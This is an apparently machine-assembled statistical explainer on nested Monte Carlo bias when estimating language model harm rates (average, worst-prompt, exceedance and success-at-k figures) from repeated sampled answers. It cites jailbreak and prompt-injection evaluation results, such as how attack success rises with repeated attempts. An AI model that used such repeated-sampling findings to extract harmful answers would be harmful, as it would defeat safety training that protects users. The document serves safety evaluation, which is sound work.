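# Nested Monte Carlo bias in estimates of worst-case and conditional harm rates from sampled model outputs

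## Prompts, sampled answers and the risk figures computed from them

Nested Monte Carlo bias is a systematic error in some estimates made by random sampling. A Monte Carlo estimate approximates the average of a quantity by drawing examples at random and averaging their values. It is nested when each example's value is itself unknown and must be estimated by a second, inner round of sampling. If the final figure depends non-linearly on those inner estimates, it can be wrong on average even when every inner estimate is right on average. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2018) worked out the general theory for machine learning; earlier work had mostly dealt with particular applications, such as financial portfolio risk.

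A language model writes by drawing one fragment of text after another at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal nine times and usable instructions for something dangerous the tenth. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five safety-trained models 313 plainly harmful requests, with no jailbreaking tricks added. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one answer to each and always chose the likeliest next fragment ("greedy" decoding). When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers per request, 74.0% of the requests yielded at least one harmful answer. Each request therefore has some probability of producing a harmful answer, often a very small one, and an evaluator who can only read answers has to estimate it by sampling repeatedly.

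### Two layers of sampling

The prompts are sometimes a fixed list that matters for its own sake, but more often the evaluator treats them as random draws from a larger population, such as everything users might type next month. The $N$ prompts are the outer sample. For each prompt, the evaluator draws $M$ answers, the inner sample, and a judge, usually another model, marks each answer as harmful or not. The budget $T$ is the total number of answers, which is $NM$ when every prompt gets the same number.

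The harm probability $p(x)$ is the unknown chance that the judge marks one sampled answer to prompt $x$ as harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls it the "elicitation probability" and reports many prompts for which it is below 0.01 but not zero. The obvious estimate of $p(x)$ is the share of the $M$ sampled answers that the judge marked harmful, called the estimated harm rate $\hat p(x)$. This rate can only be 0 or 1 when $M = 1$, and it moves in steps of 0.1 when $M = 10$.

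$p(x)$ depends on the judge as well as on the model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of how researchers count successful attacks, warns that treating the absence of refusal language as success can give high scores to incoherent text. Drawing more answers does not correct this error.

A risk figure also depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how widely the model's random draws spread. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to remove noise and gives a true-or-false test as an example. Suppose the model's chance of answering correctly varies evenly from 1/3 to 1 across the questions. Its average score is then 2/3 at the ordinary temperature and 3/4 at temperature zero. Temperature zero removes the noise within each question, but the score then describes a different system from the one people will use.

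Bias and variance describe how an estimate would behave if the whole evaluation were repeated many times with fresh answers each time (and fresh prompts, if the prompts are draws from a population). The bias is the average of the results minus the true value. The variance measures how far the results scatter around their own average. The mean squared error is the average squared distance from the true value, and it equals the variance plus the square of the bias. An ordinary error bar reflects only the variance, so a badly biased estimate can have a narrow error bar.

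### Five risk figures

Evaluators rarely care about a single $p(x)$. They care about some summary of many, and they differ about which.

| Risk figure | Definition | Use in a safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rate | Mean of $p(x)$ over the prompts | Comparing two versions of a model |
| Worst-prompt rate | Largest $p(x)$ in the set | Finding how well the best available attack works |
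| Exceedance share | Share of prompts with $p(x)$ above a threshold $\tau$ | Counting prompts on which the model fails routinely, not just by fluke |
| Conditional harm rate | Mean of $p(x)$ among prompts that meet a condition, such as a risk flag | Deciding whether flagged traffic needs a stronger safeguard |
| Success rate at $k$ | Share of prompts that yield at least one harmful answer in $k$ attempts | Estimating what a persistent attacker gets |

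All five are in use, though not always under these names. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 compares models using the first kind. When testers sent a single harmful request with no further conversation, Mythos 5.1 responded badly at a slightly higher rate than other recent Anthropic models. Jones and colleagues call the worst-prompt rate "worst-query risk" and the exceedance share "behavior frequency". *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) also uses a threshold, set at 0.95 for JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful requests. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a conditional figure, the expected number of queries before a model first complies, computed only over the 454 pairs of prompt and model that had produced at least one compliant answer.

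The success rate at $k$ attempts means little without the value of $k$. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan for an older Anthropic model, under attacks that hide instructions in the text the model reads. The attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

Those three numbers also show why one figure cannot be converted into another. If attempts are independent, a prompt with harm probability $p(x)$ yields at least one harmful answer in $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p(x))^k$. If every attack had the same 4.7% chance, ten attempts would succeed about 38% of the time and a hundred about 99%, far above the measured 63%. Presumably some attacks almost never work however often they are repeated, while others work quickly, or else the attempts are not independent.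 Either way, the average harm rate does not determine the success rate at 100 attempts. The reverse inference also fails. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, with 100 answers to each of 50 requests, notes that the best-of-100 rate does not itself estimate the failure probability of a single response.

The usual method for computing any of these figures is the plug-in estimate, which replaces every $p(x)$ in the formula with $\hat p(x)$. Whether this biases the result depends on the formula.

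### Why the average is safe

For any one prompt, the expected value of $\hat p(x)$ is $p(x)$, whatever $M$ is. The plug-in average harm rate is the sum of the $\hat p(x)$ divided by $N$, so it is also unbiased, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. This holds even with a single answer per prompt, when each $\hat p(x)$ is 0 or 1. Rainforth and colleagues state more generally that when the outer formula is linear, the two rounds of sampling are equivalent to one, since a prompt together with one answer to it is a random draw from the population of prompt-answer pairs. The error then shrinks at the ordinary Monte Carlo rate as $N$ grows, for any fixed $M$.

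The variance takes one more step. For a randomly drawn prompt, $\hat p(x)$ varies for two reasons. Prompts differ in their true rates, which contributes $\operatorname{Var} p(x)$. And $M$ yes-or-no answers scatter around the true rate with variance $p(x)(1-p(x))/M$, which one then averages over prompts. The two parts add up, and averaging over $N$ independent prompts divides the total by $N$:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{estimated average harm rate}) = \frac{1}{N}\left[\operatorname{Var} p(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}\,p(x)(1-p(x))}{M}\right].$$

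Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) prove this for benchmark scores in *Beyond the Singular*. They write the second numerator as $\mu-\mu^2-\sigma^2$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of $p(x)$. The two forms are equal because $\mathbb{E}\,p(x)^2=\mu^2+\sigma^2$.

If the total budget $T$ is fixed, then $N=T/M$ and the variance becomes $[M\operatorname{Var} p(x)+\mathbb{E}\,p(x)(1-p(x))]/T$. Only the first term depends on $M$, and it grows with $M$, so the best choice is $M=1$, with one answer to each of $T$ different prompts. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a different average, on the conditions that further independent prompts are available and that using them takes no resources beyond those needed for the answers.

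In an example of Miller's, $p(x)$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $\operatorname{Var} p(x)=1/12$ and $\mathbb{E}\,p(x)(1-p(x))=1/6$. With a total of 1,000 answers, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points if each of 1,000 prompts gets one answer, and about 3.2 if each of 100 prompts gets ten.

This is consistent with the common advice to draw several answers per question, which both Miller and Zhang and colleagues give, because they hold $N$ fixed (a benchmark has only so many questions) and let $T$ grow. In the even-spread example with $N$ fixed, drawing two answers per prompt instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and drawing four cuts it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the differences between prompts remain. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts of the variance "data noise" (which questions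 happened to be in the test) and "prediction noise" (which answers the model happened to give). Only prediction noise matters if the listed prompts are all that anyone cares about. Wang thinks this is rare, and gives the example of a driving test with published questions. It might also be true for a safety evaluator with a list of known attacks that a new release must withstand.

Several answers to the same prompt share the same $p(x)$, so they are not independent observations of the population of prompts. An error bar computed as if all $NM$ answers were independent will generally be too narrow. Miller's remedy is to average the answers within each prompt first, then compute the standard error from the $N$ prompt averages.

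### Why the other figures are not

Suppose two prompts both have $p(x)=0.5$, so the worst-prompt rate is 0.5, and we draw one answer to each. Four results are equally likely: neither answer is harmful, only the first is, only the second is, or both are. The larger $\hat p$ is 0 in the first case and 1 in the other three, so it averages 0.75. Each $\hat p$ is unbiased, and so is their mean (the four results give 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1), but the maximum is 50% too high on average because it selects whichever estimate sampling noise pushed higher.

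The general principle is Jensen's inequality. A function is convex if it curves upward, so that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For such a function $f$ and a noisy quantity $Z$, the average of $f(Z)$ is at least $f$ of the average of $Z$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,f(Z)\ \ge\ f(\mathbb{E}\,Z).$$

For a concave function, which curves downward, the inequality is reversed. Rainforth and colleagues use this to show that if each inner estimate is unbiased but noisy, averaging a strictly convex function of it gives a result that is too high, and averaging a strictly concave function gives one that is too low. Testing more prompts reduces the scatter but not this bias, so the estimate converges to the wrong value. For most non-linear formulas, $M$ has to grow as well, and how fast it must grow depends on how smooth the formula is. Their theorem does not literally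 cover the maximum, which is not an average over prompts, but the maximum is a convex function of all $N$ harm probabilities taken together, so Jensen's inequality applies directly.

The plug-in estimate of the success rate at $k$ errs in the opposite direction, downward, because $1-(1-p)^k$ is concave in $p$ once $k$ is 2 or more. With $p(x)=0.5$ and $k=2$, the true value is 0.75, but a single answer gives a plug-in value of 0 or 1 with equal probability, so 0.5 on average. Drawing two answers and recording whether at least one is harmful removes the bias, since that happens with probability 0.75. The same method works for any $k$, provided $M$ is at least $k$ and the evaluator counts successes directly instead of computing the rate from $\hat p(x)$. Rainforth and colleagues explain that this works because a whole-number power of an unknown average can be rewritten as the average of a product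 of independent draws.

The threshold function is a step, neither convex nor concave, so the estimated exceedance share can be biased in either direction. With $\tau=0.5$ and one answer per prompt, a prompt with $p(x)=0.2$ gets an estimate above the threshold a fifth of the time, and a prompt with $p(x)=0.8$ gets one below it equally often. The direction of the bias depends on how many prompts have true rates on each side of the threshold and how close those rates are to it.

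Whether an estimate of the conditional harm rate is biased depends on how the prompts are flagged. If a classifier flags them using only the prompt, the flagged prompts are just a smaller population, and their average harm rate is no more biased than any other average. If prompts are flagged because they produced a harmful answer, and the same answers are then used to measure the rate, the bias returns. In the two-prompt example, every flagged prompt would have a measured harm rate of 1, when the true rate is 0.5.

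### One prompt's rate, and a figure built from many

Asking how many answers per prompt are enough raises at least two questions, which people often treat as one. The first is how precisely the evaluator knows a single prompt's rate, and the second is how precisely they know a figure computed from many such rates.

*The Instability of Safety* finds that classifying prompts from a single answer gets 7.6% of them wrong, and recommends at least three answers per prompt, which brings agreement to 95%. This advice is useful for sorting prompts into safe and unsafe, but it doesn't justify drawing three answers per prompt when the aim is to estimate the average harm rate and new prompts are readily available.

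*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) concludes that shallow evaluation "substantially underestimates operational risk", and warns that three samples or fewer do not guarantee failure-free behaviour. The warning is right, but a shallow estimate for one prompt is unbiased, even though it usually comes out too low. If a prompt has $p(x)=0.05$ and we draw three answers, about 86% of the time none is harmful and $\hat p(x)=0$. The rest of the time $\hat p(x)$ is at least a third, and in expectation these overestimates exactly offset the underestimates. The errors therefore largely cancel in an average over thousands of prompts, but the maximum over prompts is biased upward because it tends to select overestimates.

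A summary across prompts can be inaccurate even when the estimate for each prompt is accurate. If a prompt's harm probability is 0.1, an estimate from 100 answers has a standard error of about 0.03, which most evaluators would accept for a single prompt. But if 1,000 prompts all had that probability, the largest of their estimated rates would typically be around 0.2, twice the true worst-prompt rate.

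## How the bias of a nested estimate shrinks as the inner sample grows

Drawing more answers per prompt reduces the bias, but a fixed budget then covers fewer prompts. The best split depends on how fast the bias falls as $M$, the number of answers per prompt, grows. If the quantity being estimated is the average of $f(p(x))$ over the population of prompts and $f$ is smooth, a short calculation gives this rate.

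### The leading term of the bias

Take one prompt with harm probability $p$ and estimated rate $\hat p$. A Taylor expansion approximates a smooth $f$ near $p$ by a parabola:

$$f(\hat p)\approx f(p)+f'(p)(\hat p-p)+\tfrac12 f''(p)(\hat p-p)^2.$$

Now average over repeated draws of the $M$ answers. The middle term disappears because $\hat p$ is right on average. The average of $(\hat p-p)^2$ is the variance of $\hat p$, which is $p(1-p)/M$. This leaves

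$$\mathbb{E}f(\hat p)-f(p)\approx\frac{f''(p)\,p(1-p)}{2M}.$$

To leading order, the bias for each prompt is half the second derivative of $f$ times the noise variance, so doubling $M$ halves it. The omitted terms shrink as $1/M^2$ or faster. Averaging over prompts gives a bias of $b/M$, where $b=\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[f''(p)\,p(1-p)]$. Increasing the number of prompts $N$ does not reduce this bias.

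For example, let $f(p)=p^2$, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are both harmful. Then $f''=2$ and the formula is exact, so the plug-in estimate is too high by $p(1-p)/M$ on average. If $p(x)$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true average of $p^2$ is $1/3$ and $b=1/6$. With ten answers per prompt, the plug-in estimate converges to 0.35 instead of 0.333 as the number of prompts grows. With 100,000 prompts its standard error is about 0.001, so the estimate is typically sixteen standard errors too high.

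The same excess appears when an evaluator measures how much prompts differ from one another. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, prove that the sample variance of the inner averages is too high by exactly the average inner variance divided by the inner sample size, which is $\mathbb{E}\,p(1-p)/M$ in the notation used here. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives an excess of the same form for the spread of a model judge's verdicts across prompts, and notes that it is zero if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same input. The effect can be large when harm is rare. If every prompt had $p(x)=0.01$ and we drew ten answers to each, the estimated rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.03, three times their mean, although the prompts do not differ.

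A strongly curved formula needs a much larger $M$. For the success rate at $k$, the second derivative can be as large as $k(k-1)$ in size, which is 9,900 for $k=100$. A prompt with $p(x)=0.01$ has a true chance of 0.63 of yielding at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts. With $M=100$, the leading term of the plug-in estimate's bias is $-0.18$, and the exact bias is $-0.16$. The approximation is decent even here, but the estimate averages 0.47, which is too far below 0.63 to be much use.

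### Smooth formulas, corners and jumps

Hong and Juneja (2009), as summarised by Rainforth and colleagues, assumed that $f$ has three derivatives except at a finite number of points and that each inner estimate is normally distributed. Under these assumptions, the mean squared error of the plug-in estimate is $O(1/N+1/M^2)$, meaning at most some constant times $1/N+1/M^2$ once $N$ and $M$ are both large. The $1/N$ term comes from the variance and the $1/M^2$ term from the squared bias.

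A normal distribution is often a reasonable approximation for an average of many draws, but it is less accurate when harm is rare. A prompt with $p(x)=0.001$, sampled 100 times, gives $\hat p(x)=0$ about nine times in ten, so the distribution of $\hat p(x)$ is far from normal.

Rainforth and colleagues do without this assumption. Their weaker result requires that $f$ be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that for some constant $K$, changing the input by any amount changes the output by at most $K$ times as much:

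$$|f(a)-f(b)|\le K|a-b|.$$

The graph of such a function can have corners, but it cannot jump or become infinitely steep. The function $p^2$ qualifies here because harm probabilities lie between 0 and 1, where its slope never exceeds 2. It would not qualify over all real numbers, because its slope grows without limit.

Replacing $p$ with $\hat p$ changes $f$ by at most $K|\hat p-p|$, which has a mean square of at most $K^2/(4M)$. Testing only $N$ prompts adds an error with a mean square of order $1/N$. Together, these two errors give a mean squared error of $O(1/N+1/M)$ if $f(p(x))$ and the individual outcomes have finite variance, as they always do for harm judgements.

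If $f$ is also continuously differentiable and its second derivative never exceeds $C$ in size, the bound improves to $O(1/N+1/M^2)$. Rainforth and colleagues supply the constants:

$$\text{mean squared error}\ \le\ \frac{\operatorname{Var}f(p(x))}{N}+\frac{C^2\,[\mathbb{E}\,p(1-p)]^2}{4M^2}+\text{smaller terms}.$$

For $p^2$ with evenly spread harm probabilities, the second term is $(1/6M)^2$, exactly the squared bias found above.

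Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, analyzes a function with a corner. The model answers a yes-or-no question $M$ times, and $f(p)=\min(p,1-p)$ is the chance that one answer disagrees with the model's more probable answer. The plug-in estimate is too low on average, by at most $1/\sqrt{2\pi M}$. The bias is largest at the corner, $p=1/2$, where it falls only as $1/\sqrt M$. The squared bias there falls as $1/M$, as the Lipschitz theorem allows.

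However, this is a worst case. If $p(x)$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, few prompts lie close enough to the corner to matter, and the average bias is exactly $-1/(4(M+1))$ when $M$ is even. It falls as $1/M$, as it would for a smooth formula. This is presumably why Hong and Juneja could allow a few exceptional points and still get the faster rate.

No value of $K$ works for the step function behind the exceedance share, because an arbitrarily small move across the threshold $\tau$ changes the output by 1. The Taylor formula also fails, because the step is flat on both sides of $\tau$ and has no derivative at $\tau$. The formula would give a bias of zero for every prompt not exactly on the threshold.

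Another theorem by Rainforth and colleagues can cover step functions. It requires only that the average size of $f(\hat p)-f(p)$ goes to zero as $M$ grows. The estimate then converges in all but an arbitrarily small share of possible runs, as long as $N$ grows fast enough alongside $M$. A step function meets this condition unless a positive share of prompts sits exactly at $\tau$. If a tenth of all prompts had $p(x)=\tau=0.5$, the estimates for about half of them would land above the threshold in any run, however large $M$ was. The theorem doesn't give the speed of convergence, which for a step function depends on how densely prompts cluster near $\tau$ and has to be calculated separately.

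### Splitting a budget between prompts and answers

For a smooth formula, write the variance as $v/N$, with $v=\operatorname{Var}f(p(x))$, and the bias as $b/M$. (Noise in the answers adds a little more variance, of order $1/(NM)$, which is minor once $M$ is moderately large.) With a total of $T=NM$ answers,

$$\text{mean squared error}\approx\frac{vM}{T}+\frac{b^2}{M^2}.$$

A larger $M$ raises the first term and lowers the second. Setting the derivative $v/T-2b^2/M^3$ to zero gives

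$$M=\left(\frac{2b^2T}{v}\right)^{1/3},\qquad N=\frac TM.$$

The number of answers per prompt, $M$, therefore grows as $T^{1/3}$ and the number of prompts, $N$, grows as $T^{2/3}$, so $N$ grows as $M^2$. The mean squared error falls as $T^{-2/3}$. If $f$ is only Lipschitz, the weaker bound is smallest when $N$ and $M$ grow in proportion, and it then falls as $T^{-1/2}$.

At the best split, the squared bias is half the variance, so the bias is about 0.7 standard errors. An ordinary 95% interval computed at this split will therefore cover the true value only about 89% of the time. An evaluator who cares more about accurate coverage than about the smallest error should use a larger $M$ than this split gives.

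The typical error, the square root of the mean squared error, falls as $T^{-1/3}$. Halving it takes eight times the budget, compared with four times for an ordinary average. Boumezoued, Cherchali and colleagues (2025) give this comparison in *Optimized Multi-Level Monte Carlo Parametrization and Antithetic Sampling for Nested Simulations*, taking it from Gordy and Juneja's work on financial risk. Chen, Naslidnyk and Briol (2025) estimate in *Nested Expectations with Kernel Quadrature* that a typical error of 0.01 requires around a million samples if $f$ has bounded second derivatives, and around 100 million if it is only Lipschitz. These figures are orders of magnitude that leave out the constants $b$ and $v$, which can matter a lot.

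Suppose $p(x)$ is again spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the target is $\mathbb{E}\,p^2=1/3$, and we can sample a million answers in total. The variance of $p^2$ across prompts is $v=1/5-1/9=4/45$, and $b=1/6$ as before. Then $2b^2/v=0.625$, and $M$ is the cube root of 625,000, or about 85 answers per prompt. This allows about 11,700 prompts and gives a typical error of 0.0034.

| Answers per prompt $M$ | Prompts $N$ | Bias | Standard error | Typical error |
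|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.1667 | 0.0005 | 0.1667 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.0167 | 0.0010 | 0.0167 |
| 85 | 11,700 | 0.0020 | 0.0028 | 0.0034 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0094 | 0.0094 |

The worst estimate in the table has the smallest standard error. With one answer per prompt, $\hat p^2$ equals $\hat p$, so the evaluator measures the average harm rate of 0.5 very precisely but reports it as the average of $p^2$.

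In this example, a typical error of 0.01 requires about 38,500 answers, far fewer than the million that the convergence rate alone would suggest. Nesting still uses answers inefficiently. A million answers, one per prompt, would estimate the average harm rate with a standard error of 0.0005. For $p^2$, the product of independent draws described earlier avoids the bias, and two answers to each of 500,000 prompts give a standard error of 0.0007. The plug-in rule is for formulas that have no such unbiased estimator, or for evaluators who don't use one.

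A small departure from the best $M$ increases the typical error only modestly. Doubling $M$ raises it by about 19%, and halving $M$ raises it by about 29%. The difference between overshooting and undershooting grows with larger departures. Drawing ten times too many answers per prompt multiplies the typical error by 2.6, while drawing ten times too few multiplies it by 5.8, so it is safer to draw too many when the best $M$ is uncertain.

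The rule requires $b$ and $v$, which the evaluator does not know. Zhang and Chen estimate the variance between prompts, for which the best split has the same powers of $T$, and they estimate the constants from a pilot run with two inner draws per outer draw. In their experiments, a pilot that used a tenth of the budget was enough. For $\mathbb{E}\,p^2$, the evaluator can estimate $b$ from such a pilot with almost no extra work, because two answers to the same prompt disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, so $b$ is half the rate of disagreement.

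An evaluator may also not know $T$ at the start. If more compute becomes available later, both $N$ and $M$ should grow, which would require sampling more answers to every old prompt. *Nesting Probabilistic Programs* (Rainforth, 2018) analyses an online scheme that leaves old samples unchanged and gives later ones more inner draws. Under weak assumptions and the recommended settings, for large $T$, this scheme has lower variance than the ordinary scheme with the same $T$, and at most twice the bias.

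The calculation so far has also ignored the resources needed to obtain each prompt. Boumezoued and colleagues point out that the literature usually neglects the resources an outer draw requires, although these can be large in practice. In their field, each outer draw may require recalibrating several financial models. For a safety evaluator, the equivalent might be paying an expert to write an attack. If each new prompt takes as many resources as $c$ answers, then $N=T/(c+M)$. Repeating the minimisation gives the same best $M$ as before, to this order of approximation, but fewer prompts. With $c=85$ in the worked example, $N$ falls by half and the typical error rises from 0.0034 to about 0.0044.

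Nowak recommends a different split, with $N$ and $M$ both proportional to $\sqrt T$. This split minimises an error bound that holds for every possible set of prompts, including one in which every prompt's harm probability is at the corner. For a million answers, it gives about 630 prompts with 1,600 answers each. If harm probabilities are spread evenly, the typical error of the estimated disagreement rate is then 0.0058, compared with 0.0024 for 5,500 prompts with about 180 answers each. The square-root split protects against an unusual population, and a pilot run would show whether that protection is worth the larger error.

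The even spread also makes the plug-in estimate look better than it is. Jones and colleagues found that many real prompts have harm probabilities below 0.01, and for these the bias relative to the truth matters most. For $p^2$, this relative bias is $(1-p)/(Mp)$. With $M=85$ and $p(x)=0.01$, the plug-in estimate averages 0.00022 when the truth is 0.0001. Keeping the relative bias under 10% for that prompt would require an $M$ of about 1,000. An absolute error of 0.0034 would be 34 times the true value.

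### Simulations of the rates

The theorems give upper bounds on the error, which might fall faster in practice. Rainforth and colleagues tested this on a problem with a known answer, where $f$ is a logarithm and the inner quantity is the average of a bell-shaped function. Over 1,000 independent runs, the mean squared error fell as $T^{-1/2}$ when $N$ grew in proportion to $M$, and as $T^{-2/3}$ when $N$ grew as $M^2$. With $M$ fixed, the estimate converged at the ordinary $1/T$ rate, but to the wrong value.

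They also varied the split at fixed budgets, setting $N=T^\alpha$ and $M=T^{1-\alpha}$. In theory the best $\alpha$ is $2/3$ for very large budgets, but in the simulations it was around 0.5 at $T=1{,}000$ and only about 0.6 at ten million. This gap is consistent with the theory, since $T^{2/3}$ leaves out the constant in front, but it is a reason to estimate $b$ and $v$ instead of setting $N=M^2$.

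Another of their tests resembles a safety evaluation. A clinic simulates a cancer treatment many times for each patient, and each simulation either succeeds or fails. The clinic treats a patient if the estimated chance of success exceeds a threshold, and the goal is to estimate the share of patients it will treat. If we replace patients with prompts and successes with harmful answers, this becomes the exceedance share. The same two rates appeared at a threshold of 0.35, even though the Lipschitz theorem does not cover step functions.

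The error also fluctuated as $M$ changed, most visibly when $M$ was set to $\sqrt N$. Rainforth and colleagues attribute this to the yes-or-no outcomes, which limit the estimated rate to a few values. For example, one success in two answers gives a rate of 0.5, which exceeds a threshold of 0.35, but one success in three gives only 0.33. Adding an answer can therefore make a threshold estimate worse, and evaluators comparing exceedance shares across models should use the same $M$ for all of them.

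### A fixed list of prompts

The slow rate arises because the evaluator must divide the budget between new prompts and more answers to each prompt. If the prompts form a finite list, the evaluator can sample answers to every prompt and use any further budget only to increase $M$. Rainforth and colleagues prove that the mean squared error then falls at the ordinary rate, $O(1/N)$, for any Lipschitz $f$. In this theorem, $N$ is the number of answers to each listed prompt and, if the prompts' frequencies are unknown, also the number of draws used to estimate them. Since the length of the list is fixed, the mean squared error falls as $1/T$.

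With $C$ listed prompts, each prompt gets $M=T/C$ answers. For smooth formulas, the squared bias therefore falls as $1/T^2$ and soon becomes negligible next to the variance, which falls as $1/T$. If the list has 1,000 prompts with evenly spread harm probabilities, and the evaluator again uses a million answers to estimate the average of $p^2$, the typical error is about 0.0005. The same design had a typical error of 0.0094 when the 1,000 prompts were a random sample, because nearly all of that error came from which prompts were sampled.

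The plug-in estimate is still biased for a fixed list, and the faster rate helps little until the budget is large compared with the list. A million answers spread over 100,000 listed prompts gives ten answers per prompt, and the bias is 0.0167, as before. The result also describes only the prompts on the list, so the faster rate applies to a regression test against known attacks but not to a forecast about next month's users.

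### Repeated nesting

Some evaluations have more than two layers. Suppose an evaluator draws deployment scenarios at random, simulates several conversations within each, and samples several final answers to each conversation. Users may regenerate an answer twice, so if $p$ is the chance that a single answer is harmful, the chance that a conversation produces harm is $1-(1-p)^3$. Let $q$ be the average of this chance over the conversations in a scenario. If ten users meet each scenario, the chance that at least one of them gets a harmful answer is $1-(1-q)^{10}$, which the evaluator wants to average over scenarios. A non-linear formula is applied to an estimated quantity at two levels, so the nesting depth $D$ is 2. An ordinary average has $D=0$, and the earlier estimates in this section had $D=1$.

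Only non-linear layers count, so the plain average harm rate across scenarios would still have $D=0$.

For smooth formulas, Rainforth and colleagues show that the best rate for the mean squared error is $T^{-2/(D+2)}$, which requires the number of outermost draws to grow as the square of the number at each inner level. With equal numbers at every level, the rate is only $T^{-1/(D+1)}$. Under the best split, halving the typical error takes $2^{D+2}$ times the budget, or sixteen times for the scenario example. If the formulas are only Lipschitz, that example takes 64 times the budget. In *Optimal randomized multilevel Monte Carlo for repeatedly nested expectations*, Syed and Wang (2023) state the same costs and construct an unbiased estimator that restores the ordinary rate at any fixed depth, under suitable smoothness conditions.

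The sample size at every inner level has to grow for the estimate to converge to the correct value. In a simulation with $D=2$, Rainforth and colleagues held the innermost sample at five draws while increasing the sample sizes at the other two levels, and the estimate converged to a wrong value. Equal growth at all three levels gave the predicted convergence rate of $T^{-1/3}$, and the recommended growth gave $T^{-1/2}$.

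They then searched for the best split of a million samples in two versions of this problem, which differed only in the scale of the outermost variable. The asymptotic rule, ignoring its constants, would give about 1,000 outermost draws, 32 middle draws for each and 32 innermost draws for each of those. The best splits they found were roughly 1,500, 10 and 64 for one version, and 190, 47 and 110 for the other.

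## The harm rate of the worst prompt

The convergence rates for averages do not apply to the worst-prompt rate, because a maximum depends on a single prompt and the evaluator doesn't know which one. If prompt $i$ has harm probability $p_i$ and estimated harm rate $\hat p_i$, the target is $\max_i p_i$ and the plug-in estimate is $\max_i\hat p_i$. This estimate is too high on average because it tends to select prompts whose harm rates were overestimated by chance.

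*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. A firm that always picks the project with the highest estimated value should expect that project to fall short of its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the paper's simplest example, in which all options are equally good and the estimates have independent normal noise. The highest of three estimates is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the highest of ten by 1.54. The same calculation gives 3.24 for a thousand.

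Let prompt $b$ be the one with the largest true rate, $p_b$. The largest estimate is at least $\hat p_b$, and $\hat p_b$ averages $p_b$, so the largest estimate averages at least $p_b$. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) shows that the bias is zero if every prompt with the largest true rate always has the top estimate, and positive otherwise.

### A thousand prompts with the same rate

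Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts, all with $p_i=0.01$, and draws 100 answers to each. A typical prompt yields one harmful answer, but some yield more by chance. The largest number of harmful answers for any one prompt is five in about 55% of runs and six in about 35%. The largest estimated rate averages 0.055, more than five times the true rate.

With 10,000 answers per prompt, or ten million in total, the average falls to about 0.013, which is still about a third too high. In this range the bias is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, so it falls roughly as $1/\sqrt M$, more slowly than the $1/M$ for a smooth formula, where the bias is proportional to the variance.

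The bias grows slowly with the number of prompts. At $M=100$, the largest estimate averages 0.027 for ten such prompts, 0.055 for a thousand and 0.086 for a million.

A normal approximation gives 0.042 for the thousand prompts instead of 0.055, because counts of rare events have a longer tail above the mean than below it, and the maximum comes from that upper tail.

### Bounds on the bias

An evaluator who doesn't know the true rates can still bound the bias. Van Hasselt quotes a bound by Aven from 1985 that uses only the variances of the estimates:

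$$\mathbb{E}\max_i\hat p_i-\max_i p_i\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{N-1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\operatorname{Var}\hat p_i}.$$

This bound holds for any noise, including noise correlated between prompts. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, ask how much smaller the constant in front of the total variance can be if the evaluator knows more about the noise. All their theorems have machine-checked proofs. Each constant below is sharp, meaning some noise distribution of the stated kind attains it.

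| Noise in the estimates | Constant multiplying $\sqrt{\sum\operatorname{Var}\hat p_i}$ | $N=10$ | $N=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any dependence | $\sqrt{(N-1)/N}$ | 0.949 | 0.990 |
| No pair negatively correlated | $(N-1)/N$ | 0.900 | 0.980 |
| Independent | $\sqrt{(N-1)/(2N)}$ | 0.671 | 0.700 |
| Independent and identically distributed | $(N-1)/\sqrt{N(2N-1)}$ | 0.653 | 0.696 |
| Independent, identical and normal (actual value, not a worst case) | | 0.487 | 0.318 |

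The independent row usually applies to prompts, because the evaluator samples each prompt's answers separately. The last two rows of constants also resolve a disagreement about which estimates are the worst case. Van Hasselt read Aven's bound as tight for independent, identically distributed estimates and concluded that these were the worst case. Viakhirev and colleagues show that independent noise with unequal distributions can be worse, and that the known example that reaches Aven's bound has dependent noise.

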